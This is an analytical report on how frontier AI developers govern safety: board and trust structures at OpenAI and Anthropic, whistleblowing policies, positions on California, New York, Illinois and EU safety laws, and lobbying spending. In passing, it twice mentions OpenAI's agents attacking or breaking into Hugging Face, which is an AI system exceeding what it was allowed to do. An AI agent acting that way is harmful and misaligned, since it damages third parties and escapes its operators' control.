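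Benefit status allows directors to put safety ahead of profit but does little to make them do it. Anthropic acknowledges in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that this status does not make directors directly accountable to anyone except shareholders. Both companies have therefore put another body above the board.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In 2023 OpenAI had such a structure, with a nonprofit board that controlled the company and owed its duty to the mission, not to investors. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts how the board dismissed Altman on 17 November, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Employees revolted, investors pressed for his return, and he was back four days later. Most of the directors who had removed him then left.

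An independent review found that the directors acted because trust had broken down, not because of concerns about AI safety, so the episode is weak evidence of whether a board would block a dangerous model. It does show that a board with full legal power to dismiss a chief executive can still fail if staff and funders side with him. A board that halted an important release could face the same pressure.

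### OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee

OpenAI's 2025 restructuring left the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, with 26% of the shares, but under a memorandum with California's attorney general it can appoint and remove every director of the commercial company. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can block a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. This veto is the clearest written power over releases at any of the nine companies.

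OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group assesses each model and recommends safeguards, but Altman or someone he designates ordinarily decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove leadership's ability to override the group. While leadership keeps that power, the Foundation's committee is the main check on Altman when he disagrees with the safety staff.

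The committee's independence is open to question because the two boards have mostly the same members. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign website by critics of the company, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the commercial board. The exceptions are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher who joined in September 2026. The memorandum had given the Foundation a year to add one director from outside the commercial board, and the Foundation appointed Christiano about six weeks before the deadline. The critics call this the bare minimum, which is fair as to the number of directors, but OpenAI could probably have met the requirement with someone less worried about AI.

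Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement protects the mission better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly giving out grants. She said of directors who serve on both boards that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". That potential may soon grow. Wehner (2026) reported in June, in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, that OpenAI had confidentially filed for a stock market listing but had not decided when to list.

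OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra is the closest thing to a test of the new arrangements. The company's head of safety systems attributed the decision to test results, and outsiders cannot tell whether the committee played any part.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The trust is meant to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company, who can elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors. It holds a single special share that pays nothing and that the trustees cannot sell.

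The trust has not always kept its majority. In the blog post *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) used the company's certificate of incorporation to work out who held each of the seven board seats on 7 October. Dario and Daniela Amodei held two and an investors' representative held one. The trust had four, but one had been empty since May, so its directors made up three of the six sitting members. In a tie, the chief executive normally has the deciding vote.

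Anthropic became a listed company on 19 November, with a new share structure. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, the seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general matters through Founder LLC, in which each continuing founder has one vote. The founders can therefore outvote public investors, who share the rest, on the three directors the trust does not choose.

The trust may have less control over the remaining four than it appears to. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, an aggregator's rewrite and so a weaker source, reports that the trust elects only three directors by itself. It nominates the seventh, but a board committee that the founders are expected to control must consent to that director's appointment or removal. If so, neither the trust nor the founders can fill the deciding seat alone. The Standard's *Who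 controls powerful AI?* offers some support, reporting that Daniela Amodei sits on the nominating committee under an exemption from the usual stock exchange rules.

The founders and employees, acting together, may also be able to overrule the trust. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the prospectus that they can. This fits the Institute's description of the trust's original design, which let large majorities of stockholders change the arrangement. Outsiders could not check the exact rules in early October because the trust agreement was not public, according to loops.

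The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, and would have to work through the directors. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule requiring management to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model.

Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official. Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's equivalent committee, is an AI researcher. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's trust also looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

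OpenAI has stronger written rules on releases than Anthropic, although the Institute graded Anthropic B for governance and OpenAI C. The Institute graded Anthropic before its prospectus came out, and reused evidence from 2025 on the company's structure, which did not include the founders' 50.1%.

### Companies without a mission body

Google DeepMind has no comparable arrangement, and the Institute could not establish which internal body, if any, can halt a release independently of executives. DeepMind's leaders may care as much about safety as Anthropic's do, but they work for Alphabet, a parent company with ordinary duties to shareholders. The three companies in the standard grouping therefore have little in common structurally.

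Zuckerberg controls Meta through shares with extra votes. Meta's safety framework gives its board no power over deployment decisions, and he could replace a board that tried to claim that power. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares Anthropic's founder share to his control. The main difference is that Anthropic's founders cannot simply vote out the directors chosen by the trust.

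xAI became a benefit corporation in April 2023, a month after it was incorporated as an ordinary company, and gave up that status in May 2024. The Institute notes that xAI was still calling itself a benefit corporation a year later, in its lawsuit against OpenAI. SpaceX's all-stock takeover later valued the company at about $250 billion. The Institute's reviewers found no defined authority for safety decisions at xAI, and no advisory, audit or oversight body.

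The Institute lists Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai simply as for-profit companies. In China, the government is the more likely check on a release, through the security assessments it requires.

### Whether the structures bind anyone

The best evidence that a mission-based structure can bind a company is OpenAI's attempt to end its own. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed freeing its business from the nonprofit's control, saying it needed the change to raise money. Critics asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene, and in May 2025 OpenAI dropped that part of the plan. The attorneys general had leverage because OpenAI was founded as a charity, and they would have had no nonprofit control to defend at Meta or xAI.

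Anthropic's structure strongly protects its managers from investors. Public shareholders cannot remove the founders from control or force a sale, and Anthropic has warned them that its mission may lead it to delay or abandon profitable opportunities. A chief executive who held back a model for safety reasons would therefore have less to fear from shareholders than one at an ordinary listed company.

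The same features make it harder to stop a founder who wants to release a model too soon. Public investors have few votes, the founders may be able to overrule the trust with the employees' help, and benefit status lets the company largely decide how to measure public benefit. Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell, told Boston 25 News that the real test will come when that benefit "becomes costly". Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon contract was costly, but management made that decision itself, so it doesn't show that anyone else could have forced the company to refuse.

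Critics can also point to safeguards that companies have already removed. xAI quietly dropped its benefit corporation status, and the change went unreported for more than a year. OpenAI kept nonprofit control but removed the cap on investors' returns, which was meant to send any surplus to the nonprofit. These structures protect a mission better against outside investors than against the people who run the company.

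### Safety teams and departures

OpenAI has closed four safety-related teams in about two years: Superalignment, AGI Readiness, Mission Alignment and Preparedness. *OpenAI Report Card* places all four closures after the restructuring, but OpenAI closed the first two before it, in 2024. The Preparedness closure may matter most, because the team worked on dangerous capabilities and, according to the critics, OpenAI closed it shortly before the company's agents attacked Hugging Face.

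A company that closes a team may continue its work by moving the same people elsewhere. OpenAI still had a head of safety systems in September 2026 and published an unusually broad set of tests for Astra. But a separate team has its own leader and budget, and closing it makes it harder for outsiders to see how much effort continues.

Several of OpenAI's safety leaders have left in protest. Jan Leike, who had led the Superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024, complaining that safety had come second to products, and joined Anthropic. In a similar departure from Anthropic, Mrinank Sharma, who led its safeguards research, resigned in February 2026 and wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions.

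Counting departures is a poor way to compare companies. A developer with hundreds of safety researchers will lose more of them than a developer with ten, and those who leave a safety-branded company are more likely to explain publicly why they left. The Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, so the company had few safety staff who could resign.

Who receives a safety complaint matters too. Anthropic's responsible scaling officer oversees its safety policy. Meta is developing a procedure for sending reports of breaches to its governance staff, its director of alignment and risk, and its chief AI officer, who is also responsible for building the models. The Institute has urged Google DeepMind to appoint an executive risk officer.

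### Whistleblowing policies

The Institute scored each company's whistleblowing policy from 0 to 10 on 29 points, such as whether staff can report anonymously and whether the policy covers breaches of the safety framework.

| Company | Governance grade, July 2026 | Full policy public | Policy score (max 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B | Yes | 5.7 |
| OpenAI | C | Yes | 5.4 |
| Google DeepMind | C- | No | 5.6 |
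| Meta | D+ | No | 4.7 |
| Alibaba | D- | No | 0.5 |
| xAI | F | No | 1.0 |
| Mistral | F | No | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek, Z.ai | F | No | 0.0 |

The safety-branded companies score highest, but Meta is within a point of each of them. The large gap is between four big American companies and everyone else. Part of that gap comes from differences in disclosure, because the Institute gave no points where it had no information. Google and Meta earned much of their scores from their answers to its survey, while DeepSeek and Mistral did not reply. Mistral says it has a policy, and EU law requires companies of its size to have a channel for reports.

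The companies also differ in ways the averages don't show. Anthropic scored full marks on the points specific to AI, including protection for staff who report that the company has deceived outside evaluators. OpenAI scored 2 out of 10 for that protection. But Anthropic scored zero for a separate channel for complaints about senior executives, where OpenAI and Google scored 10. This is a serious omission because Anthropic's founders control the company. None of the companies publishes figures on how many reports it receives or what happens to them.

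California's SB 53 now requires large developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel and bars them from retaliating against covered employees who report catastrophic risks. As with system cards, a whistleblowing policy written since the law took effect is weaker evidence of a developer's motives than one written before.

### How companies treat staff who object

A non-disparagement agreement bars a departing employee from criticising the company. OpenAI's agreements caused a scandal in 2024 because they put former staff at risk of losing their shares. That June, current and former employees of AI companies publicly demanded a "right to warn". The following month, Anthropic renounced such clauses in its severance agreements, before any law required it to. The Institute found no publicly reported case of Anthropic retaliating against a whistleblower.

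More recently, in January 2026, OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, an executive who had opposed a planned erotica feature in ChatGPT. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination, so the firing may have been unrelated to her objection. An engineer at Google DeepMind claims the company unfairly dismissed him after he protested against its military work for Israel. Google disputes his account.

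Meta has the widest gap between policy and practice. Sarah Wynn-Williams, its former director of global public policy, wrote a critical memoir, *Careless People*. Meta won an emergency arbitration ruling that bars her from promoting the book or disparaging the company, with a penalty of $50,000 for each breach. The Institute's reviewers thought Meta's policy was reasonable on paper but that enforcing the non-disparagement agreement undermined it. They seem right even though the memoir is not about AI safety, because a Meta engineer worried about a model would see from the case that speaking out might bring penalties. Meta also scored zero on whether it exempts safety concerns from such agreements.

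Alibaba's best-known case is also unrelated to AI. In 2021 an employee publicly accused her manager of sexual assault after the company had ignored her internal complaint. Alibaba fired the manager, and three months later it fired her for spreading false information.

The Institute found no reports of retaliation at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral. That is weak evidence of a healthy culture, particularly in China, which has no legal framework for protecting whistleblowers. The public might never hear about a dangerous test result there, or about retaliation against an employee who reported it.

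## How each company has responded to proposed safety laws

A company that asks legislators to pass a safety law gives up some control over its own conduct, because it can't rewrite a law whenever it likes, as it can its own safety framework or whistleblowing policy. Companies usually state their views on a bill in dated letters and testimony that stay on the public record.

Support for a bill is still imperfect evidence. A company that already does most of what a bill requires gives up little by backing it, and critics suspect some companies of backing rules that would burden their competitors more. A company may also have good reasons to oppose a bill, such as bad drafting or duplication of another law.

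### Coding a company's position

Each company's response to a bill falls into one of five categories: support, support if amended, neutral, opposed, or opposed through a trade body. A company counts as neutral only if it says so, as Microsoft did when it told KQED that it had no position on California's SB 1047. A company that has said nothing gets a dash. "Oppose unless amended" counts as opposed, because the company wants legislators to reject the bill as it stands.

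A trade association's position should count toward a company's record only if the company has not stated its own. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reported in mid-2024 that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic were all either lobbying against SB 1047 or members of associations that were. It added that members do not necessarily share all of their association's positions. Anthropic soon took a different position from its association's.

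The date of a response matters as much as its category. A company that endorses a bill while the outcome is open takes a risk and may change the result. It risks almost nothing by endorsing the bill after the final vote. The analyst should also check what the bill required when the company responded, since legislators often remove the most demanding duties as a bill progresses. If a company offers support only if a bill is amended, the amendments it requests show whether it wanted a stronger or weaker law.

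### SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have covered models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), the June 2024 version would have required a developer, before training such a model, to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol. The bill would have barred the developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as a weapon causing mass casualties or a cyberattack doing $500 million of damage. It would also have required the developer to report safety incidents within 72 hours and, from 2028, pass an outside audit.

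The state's attorney general could have sought penalties of up to 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones. The committee, which favoured the bill, said the duties were not onerous because they broadly matched procedures developers already claimed to follow. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published safety frameworks by then, so the bill tested whether they would accept a legal duty to do roughly what they had promised, along with audits, penalties and a shutdown requirement.

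Anthropic first responded on 23 July 2024, when it wrote to the Assembly's appropriations committee offering to support the bill if it was amended (Anthropic, 2024). One of its central objections was to a planned state agency, the Frontier Model Division, which would have issued detailed guidance that the state could enforce before any harm occurred. KQED describes Anthropic as the first major developer of generative AI to publicly signal that it would work with Wiener on the bill.

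Wiener adopted many of Anthropic's amendments in August, dropping the agency and narrowing enforcement before harm occurs. He told KQED that he made the changes largely to improve the bill's chances with lawmakers and Governor Gavin Newsom during a budget deficit, and that he would not accept any that made the bill weak.

On 21 August Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that SB 1047's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that it was not certain of this. Its main argument was that the bill would stop companies from misleading the public about their safety protocols or test results, which nothing then prevented. It also liked that the bill tied a developer's liability for a disaster to the quality of its protocol. The letter is best coded as weak support, because Anthropic never asked Newsom to sign.

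Anthropic's remaining objections, if accepted, would all have made the law less strict. It objected to the attorney general's power to seek a court order before any harm occurred, the short deadlines for reporting incidents, and a requirement that cloud providers identify their customers. It also called the whistleblower protections too broad and open to abuse, only weeks after renouncing non-disparagement clauses in its own severance agreements.

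Supporters of a strong law could fairly complain that the most safety-focused developer had used its influence to weaken one. Anthropic argued that safety practice was still closer to research than to settled procedure, and that burdensome or illogical rules would discredit regulation of catastrophic risk in general. Despite the concessions, Newsom vetoed the bill in September after the legislature passed it.

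### Two letters on the same day

OpenAI (2024) also wrote to Wiener on 21 August, opposing the bill. The letter, signed by chief strategy officer Jason Kwon, cited OpenAI's founding goal of safe AI for all of humanity and supported the bill's focus on safe development. But Kwon argued that federal agencies should handle weapons risks because they have the expertise, and that states would compete with them for scarce specialists. He also warned that the bill could slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California.

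Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was largely right, since Kwon objected to who would regulate and hardly discussed the requirements themselves, though he did mention the safety protocols and the state bodies that would enforce them.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic thought the federal government might in theory be best placed to handle catastrophic risks. But it backed a state law because it expected dangerous misuse within perhaps one to three years and doubted that Congress would act in time. On OpenAI's point about expertise, Anthropic argued that California could draw on guidance from the federal AI Safety Institute.

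Congress had still not passed a comparable law two years later, so Anthropic's doubts were justified. OpenAI's letter also gave little sign of which federal duties it would accept. It supported three bills in Congress, describing one as backing the AI Safety Institute, one as widening access to research resources, and one as funding AI education. It did not describe any of them as requiring frontier developers to test or withhold a model.

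### Google, Meta and Elon Musk

Google also opposed SB 1047. An Assembly analysis that Transformer cited listed the company as opposed unless amended, and The Markup (2024) quotes its warning that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI. A Reuters story in ThePrint attributes a similar warning to Meta, but The Markup is probably more reliable because it quotes the two companies' letters separately.

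Meta's objections were more specific. According to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, complained in a letter of "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" and of "unrealistic obligations on open source providers". The second complaint had some merit. As the Assembly committee stressed, the shutdown duty applied only to copies the developer controlled. But the developer also had to take reasonable steps to stop modified copies from causing critical harm, and a company that publishes its weights has few ways to do that.

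Industry associations took a harder line. In the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), a coalition told Assembly members that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could repair the bill. It noted that many of its members had signed the White House's voluntary commitments of 2023. Wiener cited the same commitments to argue that if companies had already agreed to these steps, they should not mind a law requiring them.

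Elon Musk was the most surprising supporter of the bill. On 26 August, days before the Assembly's final vote, he posted that California "should probably pass" it, and called this "a tough call" (Fortune, 2024). He was accepting a possible burden on his own company, since the bill would have applied to xAI if it trained a large enough model. But he spoke for himself on social media, while Anthropic and OpenAI sent official letters. xAI has been silent on almost every later proposal.

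The standard grouping of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind split on SB 1047, with Anthropic in favour and the other two against. The wide grouping adds xAI, which was also in favour, and so split evenly. Only the narrow grouping, Anthropic alone, fits the idea that a company with a safety mission will accept a binding safety law.

### SB 53

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, required much less. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called it "very light-touch". A large developer, defined as one with a model above a computing threshold and more than $500 million in annual revenue, must publish and follow a safety framework and issue a transparency report with each new model. It must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law also bars materially false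 statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

Wiener narrowed the bill in response to its opponents. He dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. He also replaced public disclosure of the risks from internal use with the confidential summaries that companies now send the state.

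Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, three days after the last amendments and before the final votes. The bill had already passed the Senate 37 to 0, but Newsom had vetoed its predecessor, so his signature was not certain and the endorsement could still matter. The bill required little new of Anthropic, which already published a framework and system cards. The committee listed no other frontier developer among the supporters.

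OpenAI's position is harder to classify. The Future of Life Institute lists it as having no public stance on SB 53, yet the institute's reviewers criticise OpenAI for opposing the bill. They may have had in mind a 2025 letter in which OpenAI urged Newsom to align California with federal and global standards and warned that a patchwork of state rules "could slow innovation without improving safety". In that letter, OpenAI argued against laws like SB 53 but did not formally ask him to reject the bill.

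The Institute treats Google and Meta inconsistently on SB 53. It records opposition by TechNet, a trade association that represents Google. But it says Meta had no public stance, even though Meta belongs to the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which the Assembly committee listed as opposed unless amended. The committee cautioned that some groups may not have had time to update their positions after the September amendments, so both entries may be slightly unfair.

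### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety protocols and report serious incidents to the state. The Institute records no position on it from Anthropic, OpenAI or xAI. Meta opposed it through Tech:NYC, the AI Alliance and the Computer & Communications Industry Association. Associations with ties to Google also opposed it, arguing that it was too broad and could conflict with federal policy.

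Illinois SB 315 goes further than California's SB 53 because it requires annual outside audits, which Wiener had to drop from the California bill. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill in 2026. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Meta, opposed it.

OpenAI's endorsement is its clearest support for a state law that would bind it, and came a year after the company warned against a patchwork of state laws. It called its approach "reverse federalism", in which the states arrive at a common baseline. The Institute's reviewers complained that OpenAI had backtracked on Illinois legislation within a month. The change still matters because OpenAI accepted audits, which are among the harder duties to satisfy with paperwork alone. The Institute does not say whether either company endorsed the bill before it was certain to pass, so the endorsements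 deserve less weight than Anthropic's letters on SB 1047.

Two further California bills are SB 813, which would give private organisations a state-approved role in verifying AI safety, and AB 1405, which would create a state register of AI auditors. The Institute's record of company positions includes neither.

### Federal proposals to override state law

In 2025 Congress considered barring states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the measure from a budget bill. Support for a proposal like this has to be coded as opposition to safety laws, because a company that supports it wants fewer binding rules, at least for now.

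OpenAI, Google and Meta favoured federal override of state AI laws in 2025. They argued that one national framework would be easier to follow than many state ones. Anthropic opposed it, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that states should keep the authority to set safety and transparency standards.

The Institute thinks Anthropic later moved away from this position, because Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 said that frontier AI safety was "best addressed at the federal level". But Anthropic had made much the same point in its 2024 letter to Newsom, so its position seems to have changed less than the Institute suggests. In both years it preferred a federal law and wanted state laws until there was one.

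A company can want a single national law and still be committed to safety. A strict federal law would protect people in states that have passed no safety laws and give companies one set of rules to follow. But if Congress overrides state laws before agreeing on a replacement, developers would have no binding safety duties in the meantime.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce severe risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. In 2023, OpenAI lobbied to exempt models such as GPT-4 from strict obligations unless someone adapted them for a specific use. Google also wanted the law to regulate particular applications rather than the underlying models. Meta sought exemptions for open-source systems.

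OpenAI's and Google's argument is in tension with their own safety frameworks. Both companies test the model itself for dangerous abilities because a small business building a product on it could not do so.

Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said in 2025 that the Act was far from ideal but workable and not Europe's biggest problem. That statement counts as neutral, but he made it after the law had passed.

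The Act's code of practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act's mandatory duties. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral signed it, though Google complained that the Act and the code could slow AI in Europe. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainty. The three Chinese companies were not among the original signatories.

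The safety-branded companies signed and Meta did not, but so did Mistral, which has the lowest overall score in the Institute's index. Signing is also a weaker test than supporting a bill, because a company that refuses to sign still has to comply with the Act.

### The positions side by side

The table gives the positions of the five American companies and Mistral. "Trade body" means that the company was opposed only through an association.

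| Proposal | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind (Google) | Meta | xAI | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047, 2024 | Support if amended, then weak support | Opposed | Opposed | Opposed | Support, from Musk personally | – |
| California SB 53, 2025 | Support | No formal position, but argued against extra state rules | Trade body | Trade body | – | – |
| New York RAISE Act, 2025 | – | – | Trade body | Trade body | – | – |
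| Illinois SB 315, 2026 | Support | Support | Trade body | Trade body | – | – |
| Federal override of state laws, 2025 | Opposed | Support | Support | Support | – | – |
| EU AI Act, duties on general-purpose models | – | Opposed | Opposed | Opposed | – | Neutral, after passage |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | Signed | Signed | Signed | Refused | Signed safety chapter only | Signed |

Google and Meta have the same entries in the first six rows and differ only on the code of practice. Google DeepMind may have a safety mission, but its parent company responded to these proposals much like a competitor without one. No other safety-branded developer in the comparison has as wide a gap between its scorecard ranking and its actions.

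Anthropic's entries are consistently favourable to safety rules, with gaps on the RAISE Act and the AI Act. OpenAI falls between Anthropic and Google and has moved closer to Anthropic over time. The standard grouping therefore does somewhat better than Meta on average, but almost all of the difference comes from Anthropic's support and OpenAI's more recent shift.

The remaining companies' silence is less informative. Mistral, DeepSeek and Z.ai probably fell below the revenue threshold in SB 53, and companies have little reason to lobby over a law that would not bind them. In China, companies tend to work with regulators on technical standards. DeepSeek helped draft a voluntary national standard on generative AI security that does not mention frontier risks, and Alibaba helped draft a binding one on labelling AI-generated content. Both companies cooperated with regulators, but outsiders cannot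 tell whether they pushed for stricter or looser rules.

Z.ai's chief executive, Zhang Peng, went further than most of his competitors in October 2025 by signing a statement, organised by the Future of Life Institute, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The table omits his signature because it was personal and the statement has no legal force, but the signature is relevant here because Z.ai has no safety mission.

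### OpenAI's call for national rules

On 9 September 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI was pushing for mandatory national AI safety rules. This was a change from its 2024 letter, in which OpenAI praised voluntary commitments and federal bills that, by its own description, imposed no safety duties on developers. The new position is still consistent with that letter in one respect, since OpenAI had always said that the federal government should regulate frontier models.

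The timing of OpenAI's call for regulation weakens it as evidence. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier, and a Senate investigation opened that same week. A company that expects regulation after an embarrassing incident has good reason to ask for it early and help shape it. OpenAI was also calling for rules in general, which is easier than backing a particular bill with penalties.

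OpenAI's position will be clearer when Congress has a specific text to consider, particularly on whether the company supports fines and outside audits, as it did with the Illinois audits, and whether it wants the national law to replace stricter state laws. If it insisted on replacing them with something weaker, its call for a national law would amount to the override of state laws it supported in 2025.

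### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to maintain internal controls, hire an external auditor and set up a board committee. According to the Associated Press, Trump described the companies as policing themselves. He called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

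All five American companies in the comparison signed the same accord on the same day, so any measure based on it would give Anthropic and xAI the same mark. They also had similar reasons to sign, since refusing the president in public would have hurt them and no court could enforce the commitments. Mistral and the Chinese developers were not part of the accord, which shows only that it was an American agreement.

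The accord may later help in comparing the companies if they carry it out differently. An analyst could look at when each company names its auditor, whether the auditor depends on the company for other work, and how much of the findings the public can read.

### Public statements and legislative positions

The Future of Life Institute complains that reassuring messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI don't match their companies' conduct, including on legislation, though the three cases differ.

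Google DeepMind's leaders and its parent company have taken different positions. Demis Hassabis has compared AI risk to climate change and said that the world must not be as slow to respond. His co-founder Shane Legg has said that AI can and should be regulated. But Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told the 2025 Paris summit that the biggest risk could be missing out, and Google's associations repeatedly opposed state bills. The Institute's reviewers called Google "largely uncooperative on policy". Hassabis may well be sincere, but there is little sign that his views influence what Google tells legislators.

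OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, changed his position on licensing. In 2023 he urged the Senate to introduce federal licensing and outside audits for powerful models. Two years later he told Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. Licensing is a heavy form of regulation, and a person could reasonably reject it after studying it, but Altman changed his mind as OpenAI was growing quickly and facing more competitors.

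Musk warns that AI could kill everyone, but his company xAI says almost nothing about specific laws. The only bill that the Institute records either of them supporting is SB 1047, which Musk backed.

Mensch of Mistral has called warnings about extreme risks "distraction tactics", and his company has not asked for strict rules. Mistral gets poor marks for this, but its policy, unlike that of some other companies, is consistent with its public statements.

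The companies' own calls for restraint are less demanding than they sound. In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Hassabis has said he would support a pause. The Institute points out that every such proposal depends on competitors in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time under terms that others can verify. None of the companies offered to pause before its competitors did. A bill like SB 1047 is a better test of commitment because it would have applied to a developer regardless of what its foreign competitors did.

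The companies have said little in reply to the Institute. Axios's July 2026 report on the index carried a response only from Mistral, which objected to the index as a whole, saying that it penalises open models, which let customers add the safety controls they need, and that letting a few companies decide in private what is safe is also a risk. This does not address the finding about public positions. The best reply OpenAI could draw from its record is that it always wanted national rules and supported Illinois when the state adopted what OpenAI considered a suitable baseline.

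The Institute also has a stake in the subject. Axios notes that it has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk, so it starts from the view that companies ought to support safety laws. One of its seven graders, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, which co-sponsored both SB 1047 and SB 53 under its earlier name, Encode Justice. Her involvement is a reason to give the companies' own letters more weight than the reviewers' descriptions of a company as hostile.

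The Institute's information-sharing grade already includes policy positions among its ten indicators. Combining that grade with the table above would therefore count the same letters and lobbying twice, which would favor Anthropic and hurt Google.

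## What companies spend on politics, and whether support for regulation is self-serving

Besides writing letters about bills, companies pay lobbyists to meet officials in private, and their executives and investors pay for election advertising. Much of this spending is on the public record, so an analyst can check whether it fits a company's stated views and test the complaint that safety-branded developers want rules because the rules would hurt their competitors.

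### Where to find the figures

A company that lobbies the US federal government files a report about three weeks after each quarter ends, and the Senate puts it online. The report gives the company's total lobbying spending, the lobbyists' names, the offices they contacted and the subjects they discussed. Outside lobbying firms file their own reports, but a company's total normally includes what it pays them, so adding the figures together can count the same money twice.

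Federal reports mostly leave out lobbying in the states, where the fights over California's SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act took place. California's Secretary of State and New York's lobbying commission publish separate filings. Companies declare their yearly lobbying costs in the EU transparency register, but only as a range, so the register is useful mainly for telling large spenders from small ones.

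Election money appears in reports to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). A super PAC is a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. It must name its donors, but a nonprofit that gives to it usually doesn't have to name its own, so the original source of some of the money is not public.

### Federal lobbying totals

The figures below are in millions of dollars.

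| Company | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 to date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | About 24.3 | 26.3 | About 19 (to September) |
| Alphabet, Google's parent | About 14.8 | 16.6 | 9.4 (to June) |
| OpenAI | About 1.8 | 3.0 | 3.8 (to September) |
| Anthropic | 0.7–1.3 (estimate) | About 3 (estimate) | 5.6 (to September) |
| X, which shares an owner with xAI | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 (to June) |

Most of the 2025 totals come from *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*, an analysis by Issue One, a nonprofit that campaigns against money in politics. The 2024 figures are calculated from the growth rates in that analysis. The Anthropic estimates assume that spending rose steadily between the recorded quarters. The company spent $180,000 in the first quarter of 2024 and $1.1 million in the last quarter of 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed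 with Trump administration*.

Anthropic and OpenAI still spend much less on lobbying than Meta, but the gap is narrowing. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). Anthropic spent $2.11 million in the same months and OpenAI $1.53 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). In 2025, Meta spent almost nine times as much as OpenAI. Issue One's lists don't include Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.ai, so they don't show whether those companies lobby in Washington.

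Totals for lobbying spending vary by source. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* repeats a Bloomberg figure of $13.10 million for Alphabet in 2025, $3.5 million below Issue One's. The likely reason is that Alphabet files through subsidiaries such as Google and YouTube (Fortune, 2026), and some counts cover only Google. Companies can also choose whether to use the definition of lobbying in the lobbying law or the one in the tax code. OpenAI and Anthropic use the lobbying law's definition and the chipmaker Nvidia uses the tax code's, so Infobae warns against comparing their totals exactly.

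Lobbying totals are a poor measure of what a company wants from AI policy, because Meta and Alphabet lobby on many other subjects. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) reports that Meta tried to add legal immunity from child-safety claims to a bill on children's internet use. Alphabet paid 111 lobbyists in the second quarter of 2026, and nobody outside the company knows how many of them worked on AI.

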